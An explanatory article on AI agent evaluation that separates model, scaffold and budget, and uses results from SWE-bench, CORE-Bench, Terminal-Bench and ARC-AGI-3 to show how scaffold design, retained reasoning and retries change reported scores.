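# Model scores and system scores in AI evaluation: whether they diverge over time, and how to report both

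## What a model score and a system score measure

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model takes in text and produces text. The software chooses the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests, and ends the run. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, similarly describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Benchmarks give agents tasks such as repairing a program or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and the result is usually a percentage printed next to the model's name.

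Labeling a score with only the model's name leaves out the surrounding software, which is also part of the system being tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9% with another. Both scores are correct, but they are for two different systems that use the same model.

### One coding task, step by step

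*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) includes the record of a complete run by a coding agent whose core loop is about 100 lines long. The task, phrased as a software issue, was to test the Collatz conjecture and find which starting number up to one million gives the longest sequence. Each sequence starts from a positive integer and repeatedly applies one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. The conjecture is that every such sequence reaches 1.

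Before the model received anything, the software composed two messages. One required each reply to contain some reasoning followed by exactly one shell command. The other contained the issue text, a recommended six-step workflow, some sample commands and an instruction on how to finish. On each turn, the software checked that the run was still within its cost and step limits, sent the messages to the model and searched the reply for a command. The model's first command listed the files in the folder. The software ran it, put the output and return code into a template, and added the result to the conversation. The second command searched the files for the word "collatz" and found nothing. The third wrote and ran a Python script, which gave 837,799 as the answer, with a sequence of length 525. The fourth printed an agreed completion phrase, and the software ended the run when it detected the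 phrase. If a reply had contained two commands or none, the software would have returned an error message and let the model try again.

A benchmark adds grading. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from public code repositories and grades an agent's patch by running the project's test suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a patch passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking those that already passed.

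The *model* in this example is the trained network that wrote the four replies, at a stated version and reasoning-effort setting. The *scaffold* is the software that turned the model into an agent: the prompts, the shell tool, the stored conversation, the loop, the format check and the stopping rule. The *budget* is the limit on tokens, money, time, steps and attempts for a task. A *system* is one combination of model, scaffold and budget.

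*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification and governance. Gulati's small agent handles most of these minimally. It keeps the whole conversation, and it checks the format of a reply but not the quality of the work. A scaffold built for longer jobs might trim a ten-thousand-line output before returning it to the model, summarise older steps once the conversation exceeds the model's context window (the text it can take in at once), or rerun the tests before accepting the job as done.

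The scaffold affects the score because the model works only from what the scaffold shows it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally. At step *t* the agent has a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which includes the conversation and any stored memory. The scaffold builds a context *c(s<sub>t</sub>)* from that state, and the model chooses an action using only that context. The scaffold then combines the action with its observed result to produce *s<sub>t+1</sub>*.

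The scaffold can also make choices that look like the model's own. The prompt for Gulati's agent included advice to reproduce the problem first and to test edge cases before submitting. If the agent does so, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Parra and Xie (2026) treat this as a measurement fault, because a fixed scaffold makes decisions that success depends on and the benchmark counts them as the model's ability. They propose letting the model make those decisions where possible, and interpreting every score together with the level of scaffolding used.

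### Writing the score down

Zhang and colleagues, who argue that on long tasks the scaffold often accounts for more of the variation in scores than the model does, write a benchmark score as *B(M, H)*, for model *M* in scaffold *H*. Their notation leaves the budget inside *H*; the disclosure form they propose files step and task budgets under the scaffold's "execution" layer. It is clearer to give the budget its own letter, *C*, because an evaluator can change it without touching a line of the scaffold's design. For a fixed set of tasks *T* and a fixed grader,

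*B(M, H, C)* = (1/|*T*|) · Σ<sub>*t*∈*T*</sub> *p<sub>t</sub>(M, H, C)*

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the system passes task *t*. It is a probability because model outputs vary from run to run, which is why careful evaluators run each task several times. The effect of *C* is easy to see with attempts. A system that passes a task in 75% of independent tries will pass it at least once in three tries about 98% of the time. If the evaluator allows three attempts and counts any success, the score rises by 23 points with the same model and the same scaffold.

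The literature uses the word "harness", the most common name for *H*, in ways that blur the line between *M*, *H* and the test. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records a broad use and a narrow one. In the broad use, the harness is everything that is not the model. In the narrow use, "harness" means the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop, while "scaffolding" means the instructions, tool descriptions and formats. An "evaluation harness" is the software that runs and grades a benchmark, and Anthropic defines it separately from the "agent harness (or scaffold)". In Gulati's run, the 100-line loop is an agent harness, and a program that launched 500 such runs and applied the tests would be an evaluation harness.

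When two scores differ because "the harness changed", a reader needs to know whether the scaffold or the grading software changed. A new scaffold makes it a different system, while new grading software only changes how the same system is graded. The two can overlap, since Anthropic's evaluation harness also "provides instructions and tools", which is part of a scaffold's job. "Scaffold" is the safer word if it is used broadly, for all the software that makes a model into an agent. ARC Prize's "Standard harness" and "Provider Adapter harness" are both scaffolds in this sense.

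The other difficulty is reasoning effort, a setting on many current models that controls how much they reason before answering. *When Agents Fail* (2026) includes it in the model's name, as in "GPT-5.5 xhigh". ARC Prize treats it as a condition of the run and lists six effort levels under one model. One argument for ARC Prize's approach is that effort does not alter the trained network. Another is that the setting has to pass through other software to take effect. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that a routing service had not passed the correct effort setting to one hosting service, so an open model performed the same at all three levels. Still, counting effort as part of *M* lets an evaluator swap scaffolds while keeping the network's own settings fixed. The drawback is that one network at "high" and at "xhigh" counts as two models, and that *M* and *C*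 overlap somewhat, since more reasoning usually takes more tokens.

### Two meanings of model-level capability

An agent benchmark cannot measure the model alone, without *H*, because a bare model answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to use a tool, but another program has to execute the request.

The closest widely used setting to an empty scaffold is SWE-bench's "bash-only" setting, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, the agent Gulati examined, with a shell and "no special scaffold structure". The maintainers warn that results from releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable. Release 1.x extracts the command from the model's written reply, while 2.x has the model issue it through a structured tool call. The releases also differ in how they set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output. These differences make the two releases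 different values of *H*, even though both are about as simple as a scaffold can be.

The same is true, to a lesser degree, of tests without tools. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found differences in prompt wording and default temperature. When it varied these for one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on so few questions. A reader can often ignore *H* for a short quiz, but *H* does much more in agent tasks. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI measurement bodies, excludes agent evaluations from its scope and lists scaffolding design among the extra problems they raise.

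"Model-level capability" therefore has to mean something an evaluator can compute from *B(M, H, C)*, and there are two candidates. The *reference score* fixes one published scaffold *H\** and one budget *C\** and applies them unchanged to every model:

*R(M)* = *B(M, H\*, C\*)*

The *average score* takes a stated set of *k* scaffolds and averages over them:

*A(M)* = (1/*k*) · Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *B(M, H<sub>j</sub>, C)*

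The average takes many runs to measure because it requires a crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. *When Agents Fail* scheduled 35,472 attempts to cover three models in four scaffolds across six benchmarks. The number of runs is a large part of why evaluators usually use the reference score instead.

Model scores and system scores can rank models differently. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, with a limit of 50 steps per task and 120 seconds per step. The "minimal" scaffold had no retries or context compression, the "improved" scaffold added both, and the "full" scaffold added self-checks and the ability to roll back to an earlier state. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

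| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |

Each model comes first in one scaffold. An evaluator who had adopted "full" as the reference would call GLM-5.1 the strongest of the three, while the average favours GPT-5.4. To see where the disagreement comes from, hold the budget fixed and split each score into parts:

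*B(M, H)* = overall mean + effect of *M* + effect of *H* + interaction of *M* with *H*

The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the average effects of the model and the scaffold, and it reflects how well that model suits that scaffold. It cancels out when scores are averaged over the scaffolds but remains in a reference score. GLM-5.1 trails GPT-5.4 by 0.8 points on average, but its interaction with the "full" scaffold is 2.8 points higher, so it leads by 2.0 points in that scaffold. The two definitions rank a pair of models in opposite orders whenever the difference in interaction favors the model with the lower average and is larger than the gap between the averages.

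These gaps are tiny. Kimi K2.6 leads in the "improved" scaffold by half a point, or one attempt out of 200. The grid shows how the definitions can give different results, but it is too small to establish which of the three models is best.

Both definitions depend on arbitrary choices. A reference scaffold favours the models that happen to suit it. An average depends on which scaffolds are included. If "minimal" were dropped from the table, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 would tie at 61.0. Zhang and colleagues concede that the field has no standard way of sampling scaffolds. The arbitrary choice behind a reference score is at least a single named scaffold, which anyone can inspect and rerun.

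### Which score answers which question

People bring three different questions to a benchmark table, and each calls for its own score.

Someone who wants to know which model is stronger needs the reference score. The scaffold and budget must be the same for every model, even if some then score below their best. Epoch AI considers a standardised scaffold usually enough for this purpose, and warns that tuning the scaffold to each model risks optimising for the test.

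A company choosing a coding assistant is instead concerned with what its staff will get. The *deployed-system score* measures this by testing the model in the scaffold its users will have, at a budget they would really pay for. Hugging Face notes that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their scaffolds are designed differently. Reliability may matter more here than a single success rate. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. *When Agents Fail* keeps the two concerns separate by reporting GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, as a complete system outside the grid that compares models and scaffolds.

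A safety tester may instead ask what the model could do if someone tried hard enough. This requires *elicitation*, which means searching for prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets that bring out a model's full ability. The result is the *best-elicited score*, the maximum of *B(M, H, C)* over the combinations the evaluator has tried. It is a lower bound on the highest score the model could reach, since nobody can try every combination. A success shows that the model can do the task under some conditions, but the model may fail only because the search was poor. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for assessing frontier capability. They are a sensible place to start, but their designers also care about cost and speed, so another setup may score higher.

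Mixing up model and system scores produces bad comparisons even when every number is accurate. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that after Astra's release, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra's score came from the scaffold adapted to OpenAI's own features, while Sol's came from the standard one. TNW had printed the same comparison in its launch coverage.

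Users only ever meet the model and the rest of the system together, so one objection is that separating them is artificial. Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes deployment, but reply that a comparison between models still has to isolate the model's part. That seems right, but they go too far in claiming that current scores are well defined only as properties of the whole agent. A reference score is well defined as long as *H\** and *C\** are reported with it. The problem arises when someone copies the number into a table without them.

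The *system gap* is the deployed-system score minus the reference score for the same model, tasks and date. An evaluator can track both scores and the gap over successive model releases. The gap could grow if developers find more for scaffolds to do, or shrink if newer models can do unaided what earlier ones needed a scaffold for.

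## How a scaffold changes what the same model gets done

A scaffold doesn't change the trained network, so it can raise or lower a score only through what the model reads, what actions it can take, how many attempts it gets and which of its outputs reach the grader. Every part of a scaffold prevents some failures and introduces others.

### Building the context

Before each model call, the scaffold assembles the model's input from what the run has accumulated (the task, earlier replies, command output, files and stored notes). Gulati's small agent sends the whole conversation, which works well for four commands. After two hundred commands, the conversation may no longer fit in the context window, or the one line that matters may be buried in thousands of lines of build logs. Guo and colleagues argue that many failures on long tasks occur because the information the model needed was absent,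 buried, out of date or at the wrong level of detail, and not only because the model reasoned poorly.

Trimming, retrieval and summaries keep the context manageable, but a summary can be wrong. If it records that the tests pass when only one of three test files ran, the model has no reason to run the other two, and the output that would have corrected the mistake is no longer in its context. Some scaffolds also drop the model's earlier reasoning, which has other effects.

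### Tools and their error messages

The tool layer takes the model's request and returns the result of the action or an error message. A bare shell lets the model do nearly anything if it gets every detail of the command right. A dedicated editing tool can reject a change that would leave a file the compiler can't read, but it also prevents edits its designer didn't foresee. Each extra tool adds a description to the context and another option the model could wrongly choose. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. This is a company's account of its own product, so it shows that removing tools can help but not how often.

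The content of an error message matters because the model often has no other evidence of what went wrong. "Command failed" doesn't identify the cause, but a return code and the last few lines of the log might show that a package is missing, which the model can then install. Too much detail is also a problem, because a full error trace after every failure soon fills the context the model needs for the task.

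Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives a rough size for these effects. Their "improved" scaffold used context compression and retries, retrieved task-relevant material, and shortened the tool descriptions. Compared with the "minimal" scaffold, it raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.5 points, GLM-5.1's by 4.0 and Kimi K2.6's by 7.0. The experiment tested these changes together, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which ones produced the gains.

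### The control loop and subagents

The control loop uses the model's latest reply and the state of the run to determine what happens next: another model call, a planning step, a handover to another agent, or the end of the run. In the simplest common design, ReAct, the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The evaluation organisation METR also uses Triframe, a scaffold that adds an advisor subagent before every action. Agentless, a scaffold for repairing code, follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, generating a repair and validating it, with no open-ended loop.

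An open loop lets the model respond to surprises, but the model can also drift from the task or repeat a failed command. A fixed sequence prevents drift, but the model can't look elsewhere if the first stage locates the fault in the wrong place.

A subagent is a separate run of a model with its own context. It receives part of the task and returns a result, so a long search doesn't have to fill the main agent's conversation. The weak point is that information can be lost in either direction, because the subagent starts with only what the main agent passes on and sends back only its result.

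Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues tested subagents on CORE-Bench v1.1 in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). The benchmark has 39 tasks in which an agent receives the code and data from a published scientific paper, gets the code to run and answers questions about the results. They ran GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI with subagents disabled, then with at most 1, 3, 6 and 9 running at once, and it scored 94.9%, 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4%. One task is worth 2.6 points, so the runs differ by no more than two tasks and show no trend. A second set of 19 tasks, mostly from other fields, gave 89.5%, 94.7%, 89.5%, 84.2% and 84.2%. Scores this high leave subagents little room to help, and a job too long for one context window would test them better.

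### Repeated sampling with selection

A scaffold can run the same task several times and use a selector to pick which result to submit. This guards against bad luck, since a model that makes a mistake on one run may not repeat it on the next. But the selector can also submit a wrong answer when another run produced a correct one, a failure that can't happen with a single attempt.

Suppose, as an idealised case, that a scaffold lets a model attempt a task five times, each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer. All five attempts fail with probability 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.17, so the system succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt.

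Attempts by one model at the same task are rarely independent, because whatever made the first attempt fail is often still present in the second. Suppose the 30% is an average over a set of tasks, half of which the model solves 60% of the time and half of which it can never solve. Five attempts at each task then solve 99% of the first half and none of the second. The overall success rate is 49%, although a single attempt still succeeds 30% of the time on average.

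An imperfect checker cuts the gain too. Let the checker accept every correct attempt, but also accept a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and let the scaffold submit the first attempt that passes. With success probability *p* per attempt and up to *n* independent attempts,

success = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*) × [1 − ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))<sup>*n*</sup>]

The bracket is the chance that the checker accepts something, and the fraction in front is the chance that what it accepts is correct. With *p* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2 and *n* = 5, success is 64%. More attempts push the bracket towards 1 but don't change the fraction, so success would not exceed 68% even with unlimited attempts. If this checker is used on the mixture of solvable and unsolvable tasks, success over five attempts falls to 44%.

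For coding tasks, a good test suite can come close to the perfect checker. Many other tasks have no such test, so a designer might ask the model how sure it is instead. Nadgir and colleagues tried this with five OpenAI models in Codex CLI, running each another five times on CORE-Bench and asking for its confidence at the end. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. No agent's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than random guessing. A selector could work with low ratings if correct answers got higher ones, but with ratings like these it would in effect pick at random, and success in the example above would stay at 30%.

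### Checking and retrying

A scaffold can also check intermediate results, such as a patch or a computed value, within a single attempt. Each check returns either approval or a description of the fault, so the model can retry before later steps build on the mistake.

Suppose an idealised task has 50 steps, all of which must be right. If errors are independent and each step is 98% reliable, the chance of success is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36%. A scaffold that catches and repairs half the errors raises reliability per step to 99% and the chance of success to 61%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

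| Assumption | Success without checking | Success with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, half repaired | 36% | 61% |
| Errors concentrated in half the tasks, half repaired | 56% | 68% |
| Independent errors, one in ten repaired | 36% | 40% |
| Independent errors, half repaired, but 1% of correct steps spoiled | 36% | 37% |

In the second row, half the tasks have perfect steps and the other half have 96% reliability per step, so the average is still 98%. Concentrating the errors in half the tasks raises the success rate before repairs, because many of the errors fall in runs that would have failed anyway. For the same reason, repairs rescue fewer runs, and the gain is about half as large. The third row shows what can happen when a model checks its own work. If it misread the task, it will probably approve the result of that misreading. In the last row, the checker is as good at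 finding errors as in the first, but it sometimes "repairs" a correct step. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate cancels nearly all the benefit.

Real runs are more forgiving than this. A mistyped command usually costs one step, and the model often corrects it unaided.

The benefit of checking also differs between models. Zhang and colleagues' "full" scaffold included self-checks and rollback, and it also detected repeated actions and validated outputs. Compared with their "improved" scaffold, it raised GLM-5.1's score by 9.0 points, GPT-5.4's by 5.0 and Kimi K2.6's by 1.5, which is three attempts out of 200. Based on the logs, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to verification and recovery. Their theory predicts unequal gains because self-checking should help a model that is often confidently wrong more than a cautious one.

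### Stopping rules

A stopping rule ends a run after a completion signal or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time or money. This prevents endless loops and unlimited bills, but it can also cut off an agent that was about to succeed, or end the run on a false report that the work is finished.

On one CORE-Bench task, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code diagnosed a crash, fixed it and computed the right value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the scaffold collected the answer. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures from ten runs of the benchmark and found that 17 were timeouts. In another 7, the agent gave up without answering.

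A model can score higher in one scaffold than in another even when more of its trials time out. Guo and colleagues compiled public results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in a scaffold where 18.2% of its trials timed out, and 76.4% in another where 7.9% did. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.8% in a scaffold where 9.7% of its trials timed out, and 80.2% in another where 21.1% did. A scaffold that lets a model work longer may help it solve more tasks and still cause it to run out of time more often.

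### CORE-Bench: one model, several ways of working

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard team originally ran CORE-Bench in a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent, which made it easy to swap models. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in that scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted an updated scaffold that used Claude Code, and the same model scored 78%. Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that manual checks also found that the grader had marked valid answers wrong and that one task was impossible. Correcting these errors raised the score to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

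Opus 4.1 scored lower after the same change, with 51% in CORE-Agent and 42% in Claude Code. The difference is four of the benchmark's 45 tasks, and its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one run for each result, so the reversal could be partly chance.

Nadgir and colleagues followed this up with version 1.1 in June 2026. They corrected or removed faulty tasks, including some whose answers an agent could find without running the paper's code, and added ten new tasks. They then ran three models, each in three of four scaffolds. In the table, the developer's own scaffold is Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

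| Model | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 94.9% | – | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.4% | 84.6% | – |

At medium effort, GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Codex CLI. The 95% confidence intervals are 36–66% for CORE-Agent and 83–99% for Codex CLI, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Within each Opus row, the scores differ by three to seven tasks, and their confidence intervals overlap or touch.

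The scaffolds were compared under different conditions. CORE-Agent had five hours per task and one retry, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes and three retries. The Opus models also ran with extended reasoning in Claude Code and without it in CORE-Agent. These differences may account for some of the apparent scaffold effect. Lack of time is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's poor result, though, since it had far more time in CORE-Agent.

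The logs show that the same model handled figures differently depending on the scaffold. Many tasks involve a question about a figure, which an agent can answer either from the numbers the code prints or by having a vision model read the finished image. Opus 4.5 read images in 3% of cases in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. The rates for GPT-5.4 were 1% in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent, and for Opus 4.6 they were 3% in Claude Code and 31% in CORE-Agent. Reading an image had a 93% pass rate after the paper's code had run cleanly. As a fallback, it had a 47% pass rate when the agent had abandoned the original code and 60% when it had given up on running anything. The authors attribute most of CORE-Agent's shortfall to these fallbacks.

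The scaffolds also differed in how their agents repaired code. Agents that found the cause of a fault and fixed it directly succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote the paper's code from scratch. Direct fixes made up 82% of repairs in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent. The gap in success rates was almost the same, 96% to 68%, on the 26 tasks where both strategies occurred. This comparison is useful because agents may resort to rewriting on harder problems, which would exaggerate the advantage of direct fixes in the overall figures.

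Both habits appear in one task, which asked for the accuracy measure that a paper's image classifier achieved. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because the links pointed to a directory that didn't exist. It left the links broken, searched the web for the published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model ran the code, hit a crash, traced it to a file path longer than the operating system allowed, changed one setting and finished. Opus 4.6 also found broken links in CORE-Agent, but it replaced them with correct ones and passed.

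Two scaffolds can get the same score with the same model by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Each scaffold solved six that the other missed, and both failed only one task. Picking the best of the three scaffolds for each task would have given both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a score of 100%. Part of that gain is ordinary variation between runs, since repeating a run in the same scaffold would also change some outcomes. Still, varying the scaffold is one way to make repeated attempts less alike, and similarity between attempts removed most of the gain in the earlier calculation.

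Nadgir and colleagues conclude that model and scaffold effects cannot be cleanly separated, because the scaffold limits the routes to a solution and the model determines how well it uses them. Their scores support this, since 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from GPT-5.4, 7 from Opus 4.5 and none from Opus 4.6. An average effect for CORE-Agent would describe none of the three models well.

The size of a scaffold's effect also depends on the version of the test. The 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank to under 8 points on version 1.1, which changed the tasks and grading.

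### More machinery, and the wrong machinery

Each part of a scaffold may prevent some failures, but Guo and colleagues found that scaffolds with more parts did not consistently score higher in public results from SWE-bench Verified. With Opus 4.5, the roughly 100-line mini-SWE-agent solved 384 of 500 issues, while OpenHands, a much larger system with file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python session, solved 388. With GPT-4o, Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, solved 38.8%, while SWE-agent, whose loop lets the model choose each next step, solved 23.2%. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR likewise found that those two products did no better than its default scaffolds.

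The simple scaffold sometimes scores lower than more complex ones. In the same survey, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 64.9% of the issues in mini-SWE-agent, 70.4% in OpenHands and 72.4% in SWE-agent with added tools. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI. Guo and colleagues warn that these figures come from public submissions with different settings and retry budgets, not from a controlled experiment. The figures are enough to reject the idea that adding components reliably raises the score, but they can't show how much a particular component contributes.

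According to the survey, a scaffold has to suit both the task and the model. Where a test can check the result automatically, a short fixed procedure may be all the model needs, and extra freedom can let it drift off task. A strong model can also do badly if the scaffold offers it the wrong actions or overloads its context. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company LangChain, whose scaffold was tuned for one model and scored lower with another.

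Kapoor offers two hypotheses for why Opus 4.5 did so badly in CORE-Agent. Its developer may have tuned the model to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. For example, advice to inspect files in a fixed order may help a model that would otherwise get lost but slow down one that has already found the fault. Both hypotheses are plausible, but neither holds as a general rule, because the newer Opus 4.6 passed every task in CORE-Agent and did slightly worse in Claude Code.

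A model's score can differ even between two releases of the same scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench was about 40% higher in Codex CLI version 0.122 than in version 0.130.0. In the later version, the agent issued about two-thirds as many commands and produced a quarter of the output tokens. They do not identify the cause. A score labelled only "GPT-5.1 in Codex CLI" could refer to either result.

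## What happens when a scaffold keeps the model's reasoning between steps

Current reasoning models write out private reasoning before each reply. For a single question, that reasoning is no longer needed after the answer. But an agent may take hundreds of steps, and its scaffold has to either keep the earlier reasoning or discard it. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, ran one model through the same games with and without its earlier reasoning, so the effect is unusually easy to see.

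### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of turn-based games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or clicks a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by acting and watching what changes. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and considered only those that at least two of them finished. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 reserved for ARC Prize's competition.

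The score depends on the number of moves, and thinking is free. If a roughly median human player, among those who finished a level, took *h* moves, and the agent finishes it in *a* moves, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 115%

An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels carry more weight. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the human's move count, when finishing the level would earn only 4%.

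Because the ratio is squared, forgetting can lower the score sharply. An agent that forgets what a key does has to use extra moves to relearn it, and a system that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human would score only 63%. The human standard is also higher than the average tester's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

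### What the model can still read at its next move

At launch in March 2026, ARC Prize gave models no tools and told each one in a short prompt that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn". ARC Prize described this as testing without a harness, but software still managed the conversation between moves. According to OpenAI, that software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still read its recent moves and any notes in its replies.

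A model in this position depends on what it writes down. In the public game ar25, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 noted by the fifth frame that two blocks moved as mirror images of each other, and it cleared the first level in 24 moves. Opus 4.7 never wrote down the rule and took 136 moves. Under the squared formula, Opus 4.8 gets 32 times as much credit for the level, although it may simply have understood the game sooner.

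ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only a move, so they carried no notes forward. When it released the Opus 4.8 results on 1 June, it changed the prompt to invite notes explicitly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the six models already on the leaderboard would keep their old scores because retesting them would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before June therefore come from a slightly different scaffold. ARC Prize appears to have announced no further change to the official setup before September.

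In September, ARC Prize began reporting two scaffolds under separate names. The "Standard harness" carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter harness" uses the developer's software features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to summarise older parts of long conversations instead of deleting them. ARC Prize calls the preserved reasoning "opaque". The adapter passes it back to the model, but an outside reader can't inspect it as they could a note.

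### Astra's scores at different effort settings

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both scaffolds. These are its results for the four highest effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
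| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to max added 24 points in the Standard scaffold but only 0.2 points in the adapter. TNW reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best Standard result. A likely explanation is that Astra had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from notes and past moves in the Standard scaffold, and extra effort improved the reconstruction. In the adapter, Astra kept its earlier reasoning, so it had less to reconstruct. However, the adapter scores are so close to 100% that extra effort had almost no room to raise them. On harder games, effort might matter in the adapter too.

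The adapter's benefit also depends on the effort setting. It adds 60 points to Astra's score at medium effort and 36 at max, so no single figure describes the effect of retained reasoning and compaction.

The adapter was cheaper in every row. In the Standard scaffold, higher effort reduced the total bill, because Astra finished games in fewer moves and each move requires another call to the model. TNW also compares the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both scaffolds. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster, so the adapter saved work even where Astra succeeded without it. If the combinations came from all 55 semi-private games at six effort settings, there were 330 in total, and Astra left many games unfinished in the Standard scaffold. The difference in scores would then reflect much more than wasted moves.

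ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure must come from the adapter runs, since a system with that record could not score as low as 62.7%.

Small differences within the adapter column, such as the 1.5 points between 98.4% and 99.9%, could easily be chance, because ARC Prize's policy is to base each result on a single run. OpenAI's published announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless advertises the top figure, 99.9%, which matches the run at high effort. According to TNW, the advance draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the run at max effort. OpenAI also changed five figures for other benchmarks after publication. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but the published table gives 62.7%.

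### The dispute in July

The disagreement about retained reasoning began before Astra. In May, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had both scored under 0.5%. Inspired by that work, OpenAI looked at attempts by its newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%, and found that it was similarly confused. Sol thought for a long time about each move and made little progress. OpenAI concluded that much of the confusion came from the scaffold, because Sol had to figure out the game again at every move.

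OpenAI then ran Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products. It published the results on 29 July, five days after ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. The scores in the dispute came from two different sets of games.

| Model and setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official setup | semi-private | 7.8% |
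| Claude Opus 5, official setup | semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official setup | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, retained reasoning and compaction | public | 38.3% |

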